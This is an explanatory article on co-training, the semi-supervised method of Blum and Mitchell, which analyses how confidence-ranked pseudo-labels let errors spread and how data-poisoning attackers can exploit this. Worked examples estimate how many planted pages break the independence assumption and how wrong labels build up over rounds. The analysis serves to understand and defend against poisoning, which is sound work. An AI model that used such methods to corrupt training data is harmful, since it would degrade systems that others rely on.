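# Confidence-ranked pseudo-labelling in co-training: how errors spread and how attacks exploit them

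## The co-training loop and the ways it can be attacked

Co-training is a method of semi-supervised learning, in which models learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced it in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* to classify web pages. It applies when every example has two separate descriptions. One model learns from each description, and each model labels the unlabelled examples on which its predictions are most certain. Those labels become training data. Some are wrong, and the original procedure has no step for removing them, so an early mistake can influence every later round of training. An attacker with some control over the data may be able to cause such a mistake deliberately.

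### Labels, views and confidence

A classifier is a model that assigns examples to classes, such as web pages to "course home page" or "other". Developers normally train one on labelled data, which are examples that a person has marked with the correct class. Labelling takes human effort, but a web crawler can collect millions of unlabelled pages. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) reports that only 1 to 10% of the examples in a typical semi-supervised dataset have labels. The correctly labelled examples that training starts with are called the seed labels.

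The oldest way of using the remaining data is self-training. A developer trains a classifier on the seed labels, runs it on the unlabelled examples, and adds some of its predictions to the training data as if they were true. These added predictions are called pseudo-labels. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Training* that if the developer added all the predictions at once, the retrained classifier would perform just like the first one. The developer therefore adds only a portion in each round, normally the predictions with the highest confidence. Confidence is the score used to rank a model's predictions, usually the probability the model assigns to the predicted class.

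Pseudo-labels are ranked by confidence because a classifier probably makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes, where its scores are low. This works only if the scores are a reliable guide to which predictions are correct. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of its predictions at 0.9 are correct. Amini and colleagues warn that the confidence of a model trained on a small labelled sample can be biased. Nothing in self-training counters this bias. The model cannot correct its own mistakes, as Ouali and colleagues note, and wrong predictions can quickly become confident ones. This is error reinforcement, which much of the literature calls confirmation bias.

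Co-training adds a second model that uses a different view of the data. A view is one of two separate sets of features that describe the same example. For a web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of the hyperlinks that point to it. Blum and Mitchell explain that the phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, and so does a link to it that reads "my advisor". They also propose using the picture and sound of a television broadcast, or the camera, sonar and laser readings of a mobile robot. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example, with laboratory results as one view and an X-ray as the other.

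The method rests on two assumptions, which *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) restates for current systems that combine several kinds of data. Each view must be enough on its own to classify an example correctly, and the views must be conditionally independent given the class. For example, once we know that a page is a course page, its text must not help us predict the wording of the links to it. Blum and Mitchell proved that, under these assumptions, unlabelled data alone can turn a weak initial predictor into an accurate one.

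### Blum and Mitchell's algorithm

The algorithm starts with a labelled set, which at first holds only the seed labels, and a large store of unlabelled examples. From the store it draws a small random pool. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Train one classifier on the labelled set using only the first view, and another using only the second.
2. Let the first classifier label the *p* examples in the pool that it most confidently calls positive and the *n* that it most confidently calls negative.
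3. Let the second classifier do the same.
4. Add all these examples to the labelled set, each with the label that the selecting classifier gave it.
5. Refill the pool with 2*p* + 2*n* random examples from the store.

Blum and Mitchell set *p* to 1 and *n* to 3, used a pool of 75 unlabelled examples and ran 30 rounds. Both classifiers were naive Bayes models, which estimate how often each word occurs in each class and treat words as if they occurred independently of one another.

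Suppose that the word "handouts" appears on the seed course pages. The page-based classifier finds a page in the pool that mentions handouts repeatedly, ranks it as the most confident positive and adds it to the labelled data. The links to that page include the word "syllabus", which no link in the seed data contained. In the next round, the hyperlink-based classifier learns to associate "syllabus" in a link with course pages, and can then recognise course pages that never mention handouts. If the page with the handouts was in fact a conference site, the same process passes a labelling error from one view to the other.

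Each round adds at most eight pseudo-labels, and fewer if both classifiers choose the same page. After 30 rounds, the labelled set can contain 240 pseudo-labels and 12 seed labels, in which case people have supplied about 5% of the labels.

### The web-page experiment

The data were 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. People had sorted the pages by hand, and 22% were course home pages. In each of five trials, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 random pages for testing and drew 3 course pages and 9 other pages as seed labels. The remaining 776 pages went into the unlabelled store. They compared co-training with ordinary supervised training on the 12 seed labels, and tested a combined classifier that multiplies the probabilities from the two views.

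| Test error (average of five trials) | Page-based | Hyperlink-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on 12 labels | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

On a test set of 263 pages, the combined classifier's error rate fell from 11.1% to 5.0%, or from about 29 mistakes to about 13. Labelling every page "other" would give an error rate of 22%.

The hyperlink-based classifier improved far less than its partner, with its error rate falling only from 12.4% to 11.6%. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain few words and so capture the distinction less well. That classifier still chose half of the new labels in every round. Its most confident labels may have been much more accurate than its average prediction, but Blum and Mitchell measured errors on test pages and did not report selected precision, the share of the chosen pseudo-labels that were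 correct. They also acknowledged that the result covered only one dataset and one target class, and they gave no firm explanation for the gain.

### What happens to a label once it is in

In the original loop, step 4 adds pseudo-labels to the training data, and no later step revises or deletes them. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Paced Co-training*, call this drawing "without replacement" and regard it as a basic flaw, because false labels are most likely in the first rounds, when the classifiers are weakest, and then stay in training to the end. Their own algorithm tests every example again in each round. An example stays in a view's training data only while its loss, a measure of how badly the classifier's prediction fits the pseudo-label, is below a threshold, and the threshold is higher if the other view has also selected that example. The algorithm can also replace the pseudo-label.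 False labels can therefore be removed or corrected, but some may remain because a classifier that has already learned to fit a false label will show a low loss on it.

Lang and colleagues discard the old selection each round. Their models relabel the unlabelled data, and training uses only that round's choices. Earlier errors can still persist through the models that do the relabelling. *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (Peng, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of co-training, shows how. It pairs a language model with a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between documents. The two models exchange new pseudo-labels every round, but each continues from its previous state, so whatever it learned from a false label carries over into the next round.

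Versions of co-training also differ in who receives a label. Blum and Mitchell describe the general idea as each classifier enlarging the other's training set, but their algorithm puts every label into one shared set. Each classifier therefore trains on its own confident mistakes, much as in self-training. Lang and colleagues train each model only on the other's labels, so a mistake returns to its source only if the partner learns it and repeats it with high confidence. This helps keep mistakes from returning when the views differ enough, but does little when both models are weak. Peng and colleagues warn that two weak models which update each other freely can collapse onto each other's mistakes. Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, stopped exchanging labels for related reasons. In their system, a language model labels all the data, and two smaller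 networks exchange only weights that indicate how much to trust each label.

Blum and Mitchell adopted the small pool after earlier versions, which let the classifiers choose from the entire unlabelled store, gave worse results. They presumed that a pool of 75 forces the classifiers to accept examples more typical of the data as a whole. With access to the whole store, the classifiers could keep choosing the most extreme cases. An attacker's planted example has no effect until a random draw brings it into the pool.

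### Top-K selection and threshold selection

Blum and Mitchell's rule is a form of top-K selection, which takes the K unlabelled examples with the highest confidence in each round, often with a separate quota for each class. The main alternative is threshold selection, which takes every example whose confidence exceeds a fixed value. More than two decades after the original paper, Ouali and colleagues described co-training itself with a threshold. The threshold is often high. For example, UDA, a training method for image classifiers, treats an unlabelled example as labelled once confidence passes 0.95 (Carlini, 2021, *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*).

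A confidence threshold and top-K selection give different results when no prediction is reliable. If the best candidate for "course page" in the pool has a probability of 0.55, a threshold of 0.95 admits nothing, while top-K selection admits that candidate because it ranks first. The quota in the web-page experiment was hard to fill correctly. About 307 pages had passed through the pool by the final selection, and at a rate of 22%, roughly 68 of them would have been course pages. The two classifiers had to nominate up to 60 positives, so to fill the quota without error they would have needed to find nearly all the course pages, including those least like the seed examples.

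However, the quotas prevent one class from filling the training data, which happens under plain ranking when a model is confident about only that class. Lang and colleagues therefore sort examples by predicted label before selecting, assuming that every class makes up at least 1% of the data. In the extended version of their paper, Blum and Mitchell add that performance was sensitive to the balance between *p* and *n*. Many later systems raise the quota as training proceeds, on the theory that early models are less reliable. Peng and colleagues, for example, increase the selected fraction steadily from the first round to the last.

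Threshold selection has the opposite weakness because it doesn't limit how many examples are added. If an overconfident model gives a thousand wrong predictions a score of 0.96, all thousand enter at once, whereas top-K selection would admit only K of them. Rahman and Caragea observe that a high threshold can also do harm by excluding varied examples with lower scores. It also doesn't exclude wrong predictions made with high confidence. Goldman and Zhou proposed a more cautious rule, described in *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011), that applies statistical tests before one classifier may label an example for the other and ends the process when no example passes.

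Under a confidence threshold, an attacker's planted example has to reach a fixed score. Under top-K selection, it has to outrank other candidates, which may be easy in a round where the genuine ones score low. Both rules use confidence as a proxy for correctness, and *C-Score* (2026) makes the general point that confidence can become unreliable once the unlabelled data no longer comes from the same distribution as the labelled data. Deliberate contamination can cause such a shift.

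### Four kinds of attacker

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) separates attacks on the training stage from attacks on a deployed model. In poisoning, a training-stage attack, the attacker adds or alters training data to change what the model learns. The aim may be to lower overall accuracy, to have one particular example misclassified, or to create a backdoor, which is a learned link between a chosen input pattern and a chosen wrong output. What the attacker can alter matters as much as the aim, and co-training has four distinct cases.

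**An attacker who adds unlabelled examples** needs the least access. Carlini describes a developer who collects training images from the public internet, where anyone who can upload a file controls part of the data. Having people check every item would remove the saving that made unlabelled data attractive. Carlini's attacker wants one chosen input to receive one chosen wrong label, and adds less than 1% to the unlabelled data. This attacker knows the type of model, the training algorithm and some of the labelled examples. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) assumes a much less informed attacker, who does not know how the training data is distributed and has none of it.

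Both works concern methods in which a single model labels its own data. Their conclusions about access also apply to co-training, which gathers unlabelled data in the same way. Their conclusions about how much harm an attacker can do apply less directly, because a planted example in co-training has two views. This makes an attack only slightly harder on the web, where someone who publishes a page can usually arrange a few links to it as well. In both settings, the attacker cannot write the label, so the attack works only if a model assigns the wrong one.

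**An attacker who flips seed labels** avoids that difficulty. With 3 positives among 12 seed labels, relabelling one course page as negative removes a third of the positive examples and adds a misleading negative. Both classifiers start from the same seed labels, so the flip corrupts both views and the second view provides no independent check. The obstacle is getting access to the seed labels. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), a work on active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label, argues that poisoning the initial training set is often infeasible because it typically requires an insider, while newly arriving data is easier to reach. A dishonest annotator or labelling contractor would be such an insider.

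**An attacker who controls a single view** is specific to methods like co-training. NIST lists six attacker capabilities, including control of training data, but does not divide that control by view. Blum and Mitchell defended the independence of their two views as somewhat plausible because the person who writes a page is not the person who links to it, though they added that their own theorem gives reason to doubt the assumption. Because of this separation, strangers control one of the two views of an honest page. Suppose that several of them link to a personal home page with the words "lecture notes and homework". The hyperlink-based classifier may rank that page among its most confident positives and add it to the shared set, and the page-based classifier then trains on the page's honest text with a false label.

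The attacker does not need to fool the page-based classifier, because neither classifier can block the examples the other selects. Some related methods do require agreement, such as tri-training, which Ouali and colleagues also describe. In tri-training, one of three models receives an example only if the other two give it the same label.

**An attacker who alters inputs only after training** does not affect the co-training loop. NIST calls this evasion. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) describes such attacks as ones in which the model is fixed and the attacker slightly changes a test example to obtain a different output. Using two views does not prevent this. Suppose the page-based classifier gives a page a 90% probability of being a course page, but doctored links lower the hyperlink-based classifier's probability to 1%. Multiplying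 the two classifiers' probabilities for each class, as Blum and Mitchell's combined classifier does, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a probability of about 8%. The error adds no false label to the training data, so later rounds do not build on it. But if the operator collects a deployed system's inputs as unlabelled data for the next training run, the altered input becomes planted training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, putting a pattern into the training data and later into the input that the model is supposed to get wrong.

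## What the theorems promise and which assumptions an attacker breaks

Blum and Mitchell gave a mathematical reason to expect co-training to succeed even when many of its pseudo-labels are wrong. If the two views are independent given the class, mistakes in one view reach the other as random noise, which a learning algorithm can average out with enough examples. An attacker who plants examples decides which mistakes occur and on which pages, so the noise is no longer random. Later theorems need less independence, but they rely on other assumptions that planted data can violate.

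### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem uses the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a class of rules is learnable if some algorithm, given enough random examples, will very probably find a rule whose error rate is below any level chosen in advance. The class is learnable with classification noise if this remains true when each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability below one half.

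Theorem 1 assumes what Blum and Mitchell call a weakly useful predictor. This is a rule for the first view that labels a reasonable share of pages positive, and those pages are in fact positive noticeably more often than pages in general. Their example is the word "handouts" as a sign of a course page. The seed labels are needed only to supply this predictor. A learner that has it can learn an accurate classifier from unlabelled data alone, if the views are conditionally independent and the rules for the second view are learnable with classification noise.

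The proof uses the predictor's output on the page text as a label for the link text. Let *r* be the share of all pages that are positive, *c* the share the predictor labels positive, and *q* the share of those that really are positive. The predictor labels a positive page negative at the rate α = 1 − *qc*/*r*, and a negative page positive at the rate β = (1 − *q*)*c*/(1 − *r*). Under conditional independence, the link text of a mislabelled positive page is a random draw from the link texts of all positive pages, so the errors don't cluster on any particular wording. The learner trained on link text therefore gets labels with random noise, at a different rate for each class.

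Blum and Mitchell prove in a lemma that learning is still possible if α + β is less than 1. When α is the larger rate, the learner can turn each negative label into a positive one with probability (α − β)/(1 + α − β). Both classes then have the same noise rate, α/(1 + α − β), which is below one half exactly when α + β is below 1. Substituting the two rates gives

α + β = 1 − *c*(*q* − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)).

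The sum is below 1 whenever *q* exceeds *r*, so even a slight advantage is enough, although the running time grows as the sum approaches 1.

Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, as in the web-page experiment, that "handouts" occurs on 10% of pages, and that 80% of those are course pages. In 1,000 pages, the word then gives these labels:

| | Word present, labelled positive | Word absent, labelled negative | Total |
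|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Other pages | 20 | 760 | 780 |

The noise rates are α = 140/220 = 0.636 and β = 20/780 = 0.026. Their sum is 0.662, which is below 1, so the theorem still applies even though the word misses nearly two-thirds of the course pages. If the learner randomly flips 37.9% of the negative labels to positive, both classes have a noise rate of 39.5%.

Choosing the classifier that best fits the noisy labels can select the wrong one. In this example, a classifier that calls every page negative disagrees with 100 of the 1,000 labels, while a perfect classifier disagrees with 160. In the extended version of their paper, Blum and Mitchell avoid this problem by measuring disagreement separately for each label. They add the fraction of negative-labelled pages that the classifier calls positive to the fraction of positive-labelled pages that it calls negative.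 The perfect classifier scores 140/900 + 20/100, or 0.356, and the all-negative classifier scores 1, so the perfect classifier now has the lower score.

### What it costs to break the theorem

An attacker could try to make the word useless as a sign of a course page by planting non-course pages that contain it. If the links to these pages look like the links to any other non-course page, the views remain independent and only β rises. With *m* planted pages, course pages make up 80/(100 + *m*) of the pages with the word and 220/(1,000 + *m*) of all pages. These shares are equal at about *m* = 414, where α + β reaches 1 and the word no longer carries any information about the class. The attacker has to add 414 pages for every 1,000 honest ones, so planted pages make up 29% of the resulting collection.

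Breaking the independence assumption takes much less effort. Suppose that 10 of the 780 honest non-course pages have links with the phrase "alumni newsletter". The word "handouts" would normally give 2.6% of them a false positive label, which is 0.26 pages on average. The attacker then plants six non-course pages that contain "handouts" and have links reading "alumni newsletter". About 39% of the 16 pages with that phrase now have a positive label, compared with only 36% of genuine course pages, many of which don't contain "handouts". For the hyperlink-based learner, the phrase is therefore at least as strong a sign of a course page as the honest wording is.

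The overall noise rates hardly change (their sum rises from 0.662 to 0.669), so an operator who checked the theorem's condition on average would find nothing wrong. In this example, the attacker needs about 53 planted pages for every 100 honest non-course pages that share the targeted link text. Targeting all 780 honest non-course pages takes 414 planted pages, and targeting 10 takes six. Only pages with the targeted phrase receive wrong labels. The harm also depends on a learner flexible enough to treat the phrase separately, which naive Bayes can do to some extent because it estimates a frequency for every word.

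The easier attack requires control over how the two views pair up. An attacker who can write page text but not influence the links can't concentrate the errors on one phrase, and needs closer to the full effort. An attacker who can write only links can still choose which existing pages to link to, and so effectively chooses both views without editing any page.

### Random labelling and top-K selection

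Theorem 1 concerns a predictor that labels a random sample of pages, whereas the web-page algorithm labels only the pages that rank highest. Under exact independence, this difference would matter less than it seems, because if the page-based classifier selects pages by their text alone, the link texts of the course pages it selects are still a random draw from those of all course pages. But the classifiers share one training set, so each also trains on pages it selected itself, and these are not random draws in its own view.

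The theorem also covers only a single transfer of labels from one view to the other, whereas the algorithm ran for 30 rounds. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester found no apparent relationship between the theorem and Blum and Mitchell's iterative algorithm.

Once an attacker has broken independence, ranking can increase the damage. Six planted pages make up, on average, 0.6% of a random sample from the enlarged collection. But if they repeat "handouts" often enough to rank first, and the page-based classifier can choose from the whole store, they fill its positive quota for six rounds. A random pool of 75 slows this, because the first pool contains on average about half a planted page.

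Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, point out that confident examples are not guaranteed to give better results than random ones, and that linking confidence to label quality takes strong assumptions. They therefore proved their bounds for random selection and treated it as the worst case, because a developer who distrusts the confidence scores can always select at random. This works only if the developer knows that the scores are unreliable. Otherwise, an attacker can make top-K selection worse than random selection by designing false examples that receive high confidence.

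### One inconsistent example in the graph of views

Blum and Mitchell also represent the data as a bipartite graph, a network in which every line joins a point in one set to a point in another. Each page text is a point on the left, each link text is a point on the right, and each possible page is a line joining its page text to its link text. If each view alone is enough to determine the class, two pages that share either text must have the same label. All pages in a connected component, meaning those that can be reached from one another along the lines, therefore have the same label.

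This explains how unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels a learner needs. A learner that only memorises, and predicts a page's label only when it follows from the graph, needs one labelled page per component, however many pages the component contains. As more unlabelled pages arrive, components merge and fewer labels are needed. If the full graph has *k* components, the number of labels needed for a given error rate grows in proportion to *k*.

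An attacker can add a page with the text of a course page and the link text of a personal home page. In the graph, this page is a line that joins a positive component to a negative one, so the memorising learner must give both the same label. If the only seed label in the merged component is for a course page, the learner labels every home page in it as a course page.

Under full conditional independence, the graph has two components, one for each class, and only four labellings are consistent with it: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. A single inconsistent page rules out the correct labelling and its reverse, leaving only all positive and all negative.

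A statistical learner is less fragile, because one page in a large collection has little effect. Blum and Mitchell expected real data to contain some inconsistent pages, so the extended version of their paper includes a second theorem that allows for them. Suppose that in the example above, 5% of pages look like course pages only in their text and another 5% only in their links. If the views are otherwise independent, the margin by which α + β falls short of 1 shrinks from 0.338 to 0.240. Learning takes longer but still works with a tenth of all pages inconsistent. The theorem assumes that the inconsistent pages are random in their other details, but an attacker has no reason to make them so.

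### Agreement between the views

Dasgupta and colleagues kept the independence assumption but proved a bound that a developer can calculate from unlabelled data. Their rules may decline to give a label, just as a classifier may hold back its low-confidence predictions. If two rules use independent views and still agree on most pages, only the class can explain their agreement, so the rate at which they disagree limits how often either can be wrong.

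Suppose the page-based rule disagrees with 5% of the hyperlink-based rule's "course page" labels, in a sample so large that sampling error is negligible. The bound on the page-based rule's error for course pages is then 0.05/(0.95 − 0.05), or 5.6%. The calculation must succeed for each class separately, which prevents two rules that call every page "other" from getting a good bound merely by agreeing. A few labelled examples are still needed to match each group of pages to its class.

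Independence is essential here too. If an attacker plants conference pages that have the text and links of a course page, both rules label them as course pages. The measured agreement rises even though accuracy falls, and the developer can't detect this from the unlabelled data.

### Expansion instead of independence

Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. The page-based classifier and the hyperlink-based classifier are each confident on some set of positive pages. The data are expanding if, whatever those two sets are, the share of positive pages in exactly one set is at least a fixed fraction of the share in both or the share in neither, whichever is smaller. In other words, there must always be enough pages on which only one classifier is confident, so that its labels can be used to train the other.

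Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with clusters. Suppose that pages fall into groups by their text and into other groups by their links, and that each group of texts occurs with only three groups of links. The views are far from independent, but a label can still spread from one group to its three neighbours, then to their neighbours, until it covers the class. They proved that co-training succeeds on expanding data over repeated rounds, and that it needs more rounds as the expansion fraction gets smaller. Under independence, one round would be enough, so their theorem is the one that explains why co-training repeats its rounds.

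The weaker condition on the data comes with a stronger condition on the classifiers, which must never be confident and wrong. One algorithm that meets this condition draws the smallest rectangle enclosing the positive examples. Given only true positives, it never includes a negative. But a single planted example outside the true region stretches the rectangle, and the algorithm then treats everything in the added area as positive.

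Balcan and colleagues also examined what happens when this condition fails, using a heuristic model and a simulation without an attacker. Their simulated graph had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters on each side, and every cluster on the left had three neighbours on the right. Each neighbour belonged to the wrong class with a probability of 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Confidence spread from the positive clusters and at first covered mostly positives, but once it leaked into the negative clusters it grew exponentially there as well. Overall accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. In the model, accuracy for classes of equal size peaks when the share of positives covered and the share of negatives wrongly covered add up to 1. The wrong connections in the simulation were random, but an attacker could place them next to the clusters that confidence reaches first.

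Researchers still use expansion to explain how one model can overcome another's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) studies a strong model trained on a weak model's pseudo-labels. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can learn. The weak model labels these overlapping examples fairly accurately, so the strong model learns the hard pattern from them and can then correct the weak model's labels on examples that contain only the hard pattern. Labels pass in only one direction here, but the same argument applies to each half of the co-training loop. In both settings, it assumes that the labels on overlapping examples are mostly right. An attacker could break this assumption by planting examples that pair a misleading easy pattern with a genuine hard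 one, which would teach the strong model the wrong meaning of the hard pattern.

### Disagreement and the end of improvement

Wang and Zhou's analysis assumes neither independence nor expansion. It estimates how much information one classifier has that the other lacks as the rate at which the two disagree minus the error rate of the classifier that supplies the labels. For their bound to guarantee an improvement, the initial disagreement must exceed one classifier's error rate plus half the other's. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 12% of pages would have to disagree on more than 18%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 21%, which is enough.

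This is compatible with the agreement that Dasgupta and colleagues require, because the two results apply at different stages. Classifiers that disagree at the start can learn from each other, and their agreement at the end suggests that they have done so.

Wang and Zhou also explain why improvement stops. As the classifiers label more examples for each other, they disagree less. Co-training then turns into self-training, and further rounds can make the classifiers worse. Even with independent views, the guarantee of improvement for two classifiers that start with 12% error ends at about 8%. Blum and Mitchell's theorem has no such limit. The limit arises in Wang and Zhou's analysis because the classifiers learn from a mixture that contains each other's false labels, which is not the true distribution.

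A developer can measure how often the two classifiers disagree on unlabelled data, but not how much of that disagreement comes from error. If planted pages mislead the hyperlink-based classifier, it may disagree more often with the page-based classifier. The increase looks like useful new information unless someone checks the labels.

### Does more unlabelled data always help?

*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* gives a much more optimistic result, an upper bound on the final error that shrinks steadily as the amount of unlabelled data grows. The bound is the error on the labelled examples plus standard allowances for limited data, minus a benefit term. This term increases with the proportion of unlabelled data, the agreement between the classifiers and the independence of the views.

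The result assumes conditional independence and also assumes that confident pseudo-labels are correct with high probability. The second assumption rules out the problem an attacker creates, which is confident pseudo-labels that are wrong. Planted examples increase the amount of unlabelled data and can increase agreement, so the benefit term may grow while the labels get worse. The term uses a single overall rate of disagreement, without the class-by-class check that Dasgupta and colleagues included, so two classifiers that label every page "other" would get full credit for agreeing. The size of the term is also uncertain, because the proof gives an argument for the direction in which each factor moves it but no formula.

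The proofs also describe a different procedure from the proposed algorithm. In the proofs, one classifier labels examples drawn at random, whereas the algorithm keeps only examples above a confidence threshold and then takes the top *k*.

The accompanying claim that errors shrink geometrically from round to round also has a gap. The proof bounds each classifier's new error by a weighted average of the two old errors plus a small constant. Ignoring the constant, if the old errors are 20% and 10% and the weights are equal, the bound is 15% for both classifiers in this round and the next. Averaging brings the errors closer together but can't push them both towards zero. The proof correctly shows that the larger error is at most its old value plus the constant, but then multiplies the old value by a factor below 1 without justification. The argument therefore doesn't establish that more unlabelled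 data always helps, though it may well help when nobody has tampered with the data and the views are good.

### Random noise and malicious noise

All these guarantees depend on who or what chooses the errors. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed the worst case. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary supplies any example it chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm.

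For almost any class of rules, it is provably impossible for an algorithm to guarantee an error rate below ε once the fraction of malicious examples in the training data, η, reaches ε/(1 + ε). For example, an algorithm can guarantee 90% accuracy only if malicious examples make up less than 9.1% of the data. More data or computing power doesn't raise this limit.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose lab pages are positive and make up 100 of 1,000 positive examples, while club pages are negative and make up 100 of 1,000 negative examples. The adversary adds 100 club pages labelled positive and 100 lab pages labelled negative, so 9.1% of the 1,100 examples with each label are the adversary's. If club pages were positive and lab pages negative, the adversary could do the reverse and produce identical data. The learner therefore has to guess which pages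 are positive, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of each class.

Random noise is far easier to tolerate than adversarial noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy at any random noise rate safely below 50%, while the rate of adversarial noise is essentially a lower bound on the achievable error. In the "handouts" example, co-training could learn from labels with 39.5% random noise. If an adversary chose the errors, less than a quarter of that amount would be too much.

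Kearns and Li showed that algorithms that learn from positive examples alone, as the expansion theorem requires, can tolerate even fewer errors. With 100 yes-or-no features and rules that join conditions on them with "and", such an algorithm can't guarantee 90% accuracy once about 0.1% of its examples are wrong. This limit applies to random label errors as well as malicious ones.

In co-training, an attacker who can only add unlabelled pages can still in effect choose their labels, as the adversary in this model does. The page-based classifier assigns the labels, and the attacker can choose page text that will get the desired one. The hyperlink-based classifier then receives the attacker's link text with the attacker's chosen label, which is a malicious example in Kearns and Li's sense.

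Kearns and Li's result for small amounts of malicious noise is more hopeful. With enough data, a learner that minimises its disagreements with the training labels can reach an error rate of ε if η is below ε/4, although the computation may be impractical. For 90% accuracy, the guarantee requires that fewer than 2.5% of the training examples be malicious. Top-K selection can make the malicious share of the training set much larger than that of the unlabelled store. In the web-page experiment, six planted pages would be 0.8% of the store. If the classifiers selected all six as positives, the planted pages would make up at least 9.5% of the positive training examples, of which there could be at most 63.

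## A round-by-round calculation of how wrong labels multiply

When classifiers select planted pages and retrain on them, they also become more likely to mislabel other pages in later rounds. A small model illustrates how quickly these errors can build up. Its values were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and don't come from a real system.

### The recurrence

Let *e* be the share of wrong labels in the training set, and suppose the classifiers mislabel a share *a* + *be* of the honest examples they pick next. The base rate *a* is the share they would mislabel even with clean training labels. The feedback rate *b* measures how strongly existing wrong labels lead to new ones. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5, the classifiers mislabel 2% of these examples if the training labels are all correct, and 7% if 10% of the training labels are wrong.

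The share of wrong labels settles when new picks are wrong as often as the labels already in the set. Solving *e* = *a* + *be* gives

*e* = *a*/(1 − *b*),

which is 4% here, or twice the base rate. With *b* = 0.8 it is 10%. If *b* reaches 1, errors have no level at which to settle.

*Self-Training of Halfspaces with Generalization Guarantees under Massart Mislabeling Noise Model* (2021), a theoretical analysis of linear classifiers, uses the same kind of accounting. It describes the noise in each round as the original corruption of the labelled data plus whatever each round's classifier has added.

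The feedback rate depends partly on how closely a model fits its training labels. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 passes over the training data between labelling rounds. With 50 passes, the pseudo-labels got worse, and in one test on prominence (emphasis in speech) their F1 score fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

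A result from Lang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of *b* in co-training. In one round on a question-classification task, 61% of one model's confident labels for one question type were wrong. The other model trained on those labels, and 42% of the new labels it proposed were wrong. If *a* were 2%, *b* would be about 0.66, but one question type in one round isn't enough to establish a general value.

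### An attacker who captures a tenth of the picks

Now suppose that planted examples take a share *s* of the selected places in every round, always with a wrong label. The classifiers fill the other places with honest examples and make their usual mistakes, so the share of wrong labels among new picks is *s* + (1 − *s*)(*a* + *be*). The long-run level becomes

*e* = [*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] / [1 − (1 − *s*)*b*].

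With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5, an attacker who captures 10% of the picks raises the long-run share of wrong labels from 4% to about 21%.

A training set that starts with correct seed labels takes time to reach that level. With the sizes from the web-page experiment, it starts with 12 correct labels and gains 8 per round. In the first round of the attack, 11.8% of the new labels are wrong on average, which makes 4.7% of all labels wrong. In the second round, 13.9% of the new labels are wrong, and the share of all labels that are wrong rises to 7.3%. After 30 rounds, that share is 17%.

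| Illustrative share of wrong labels (*a* = 0.02) | After 30 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5, no attack | 3% | 4% |
| *b* = 0.5, 10% of picks captured | 17% | 21% |
| *b* = 0.8, no attack | 4% | 10% |
| *b* = 0.8, 10% of picks captured | 23% | 42% |

With *b* = 0.5, the attacked training set ends with about 43 wrong labels out of 252. The attacker supplied 24 of them. The other 19 are on ordinary pages that the classifiers mislabelled, compared with about 8 such errors without the attack.

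Stronger feedback causes more errors in the long run, but they take longer to build up because old labels stay in the training set and dilute the new ones. Without an attack, the set must grow to about 4 times its size to halve the remaining distance to the long-run error level when *b* is 0.5, and to about 32 times its size when *b* is 0.8. A short run can therefore show few errors even though it is still far from that level.

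### Two models that label only for each other

Amini and colleagues describe co-training as a form of self-training in which classifiers learn from each other's predictions. Wang and Zhou say that training each model only on its partner's labels reduces the risk of overfitting. In that setup, the recurrence becomes two linked equations.

Suppose that the attacker captures 10% of the first model's picks and none of the second's. Let *x* be the share of wrong labels that the first model gives to the second, and *y* the share that it gets back. Then

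*x* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(*a* + *by*) and *y* = *a* + *bx*.

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5, *x* settles at about 16% and *y* at about 10%. The second model gets the worse training data, even though the attacker never interfered with its picks.

Keeping the training sets separate barely changes the average share of wrong labels. If both models shared one set, the attacker would capture 5% of all picks and the long-run share of wrong labels would be 13.1%. With separate sets, the average is 13.3%. If the attacker captures 10% of both models' picks, wrong labels reach 21% of each training set, as with a single model.

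A second model helps more when it lowers *b*, as it should if the views are independent. If *b* fell to 0.2, *x* would be about 13% and *y* less than 5%. But *x* can't fall below the 10% that the attacker captures directly.

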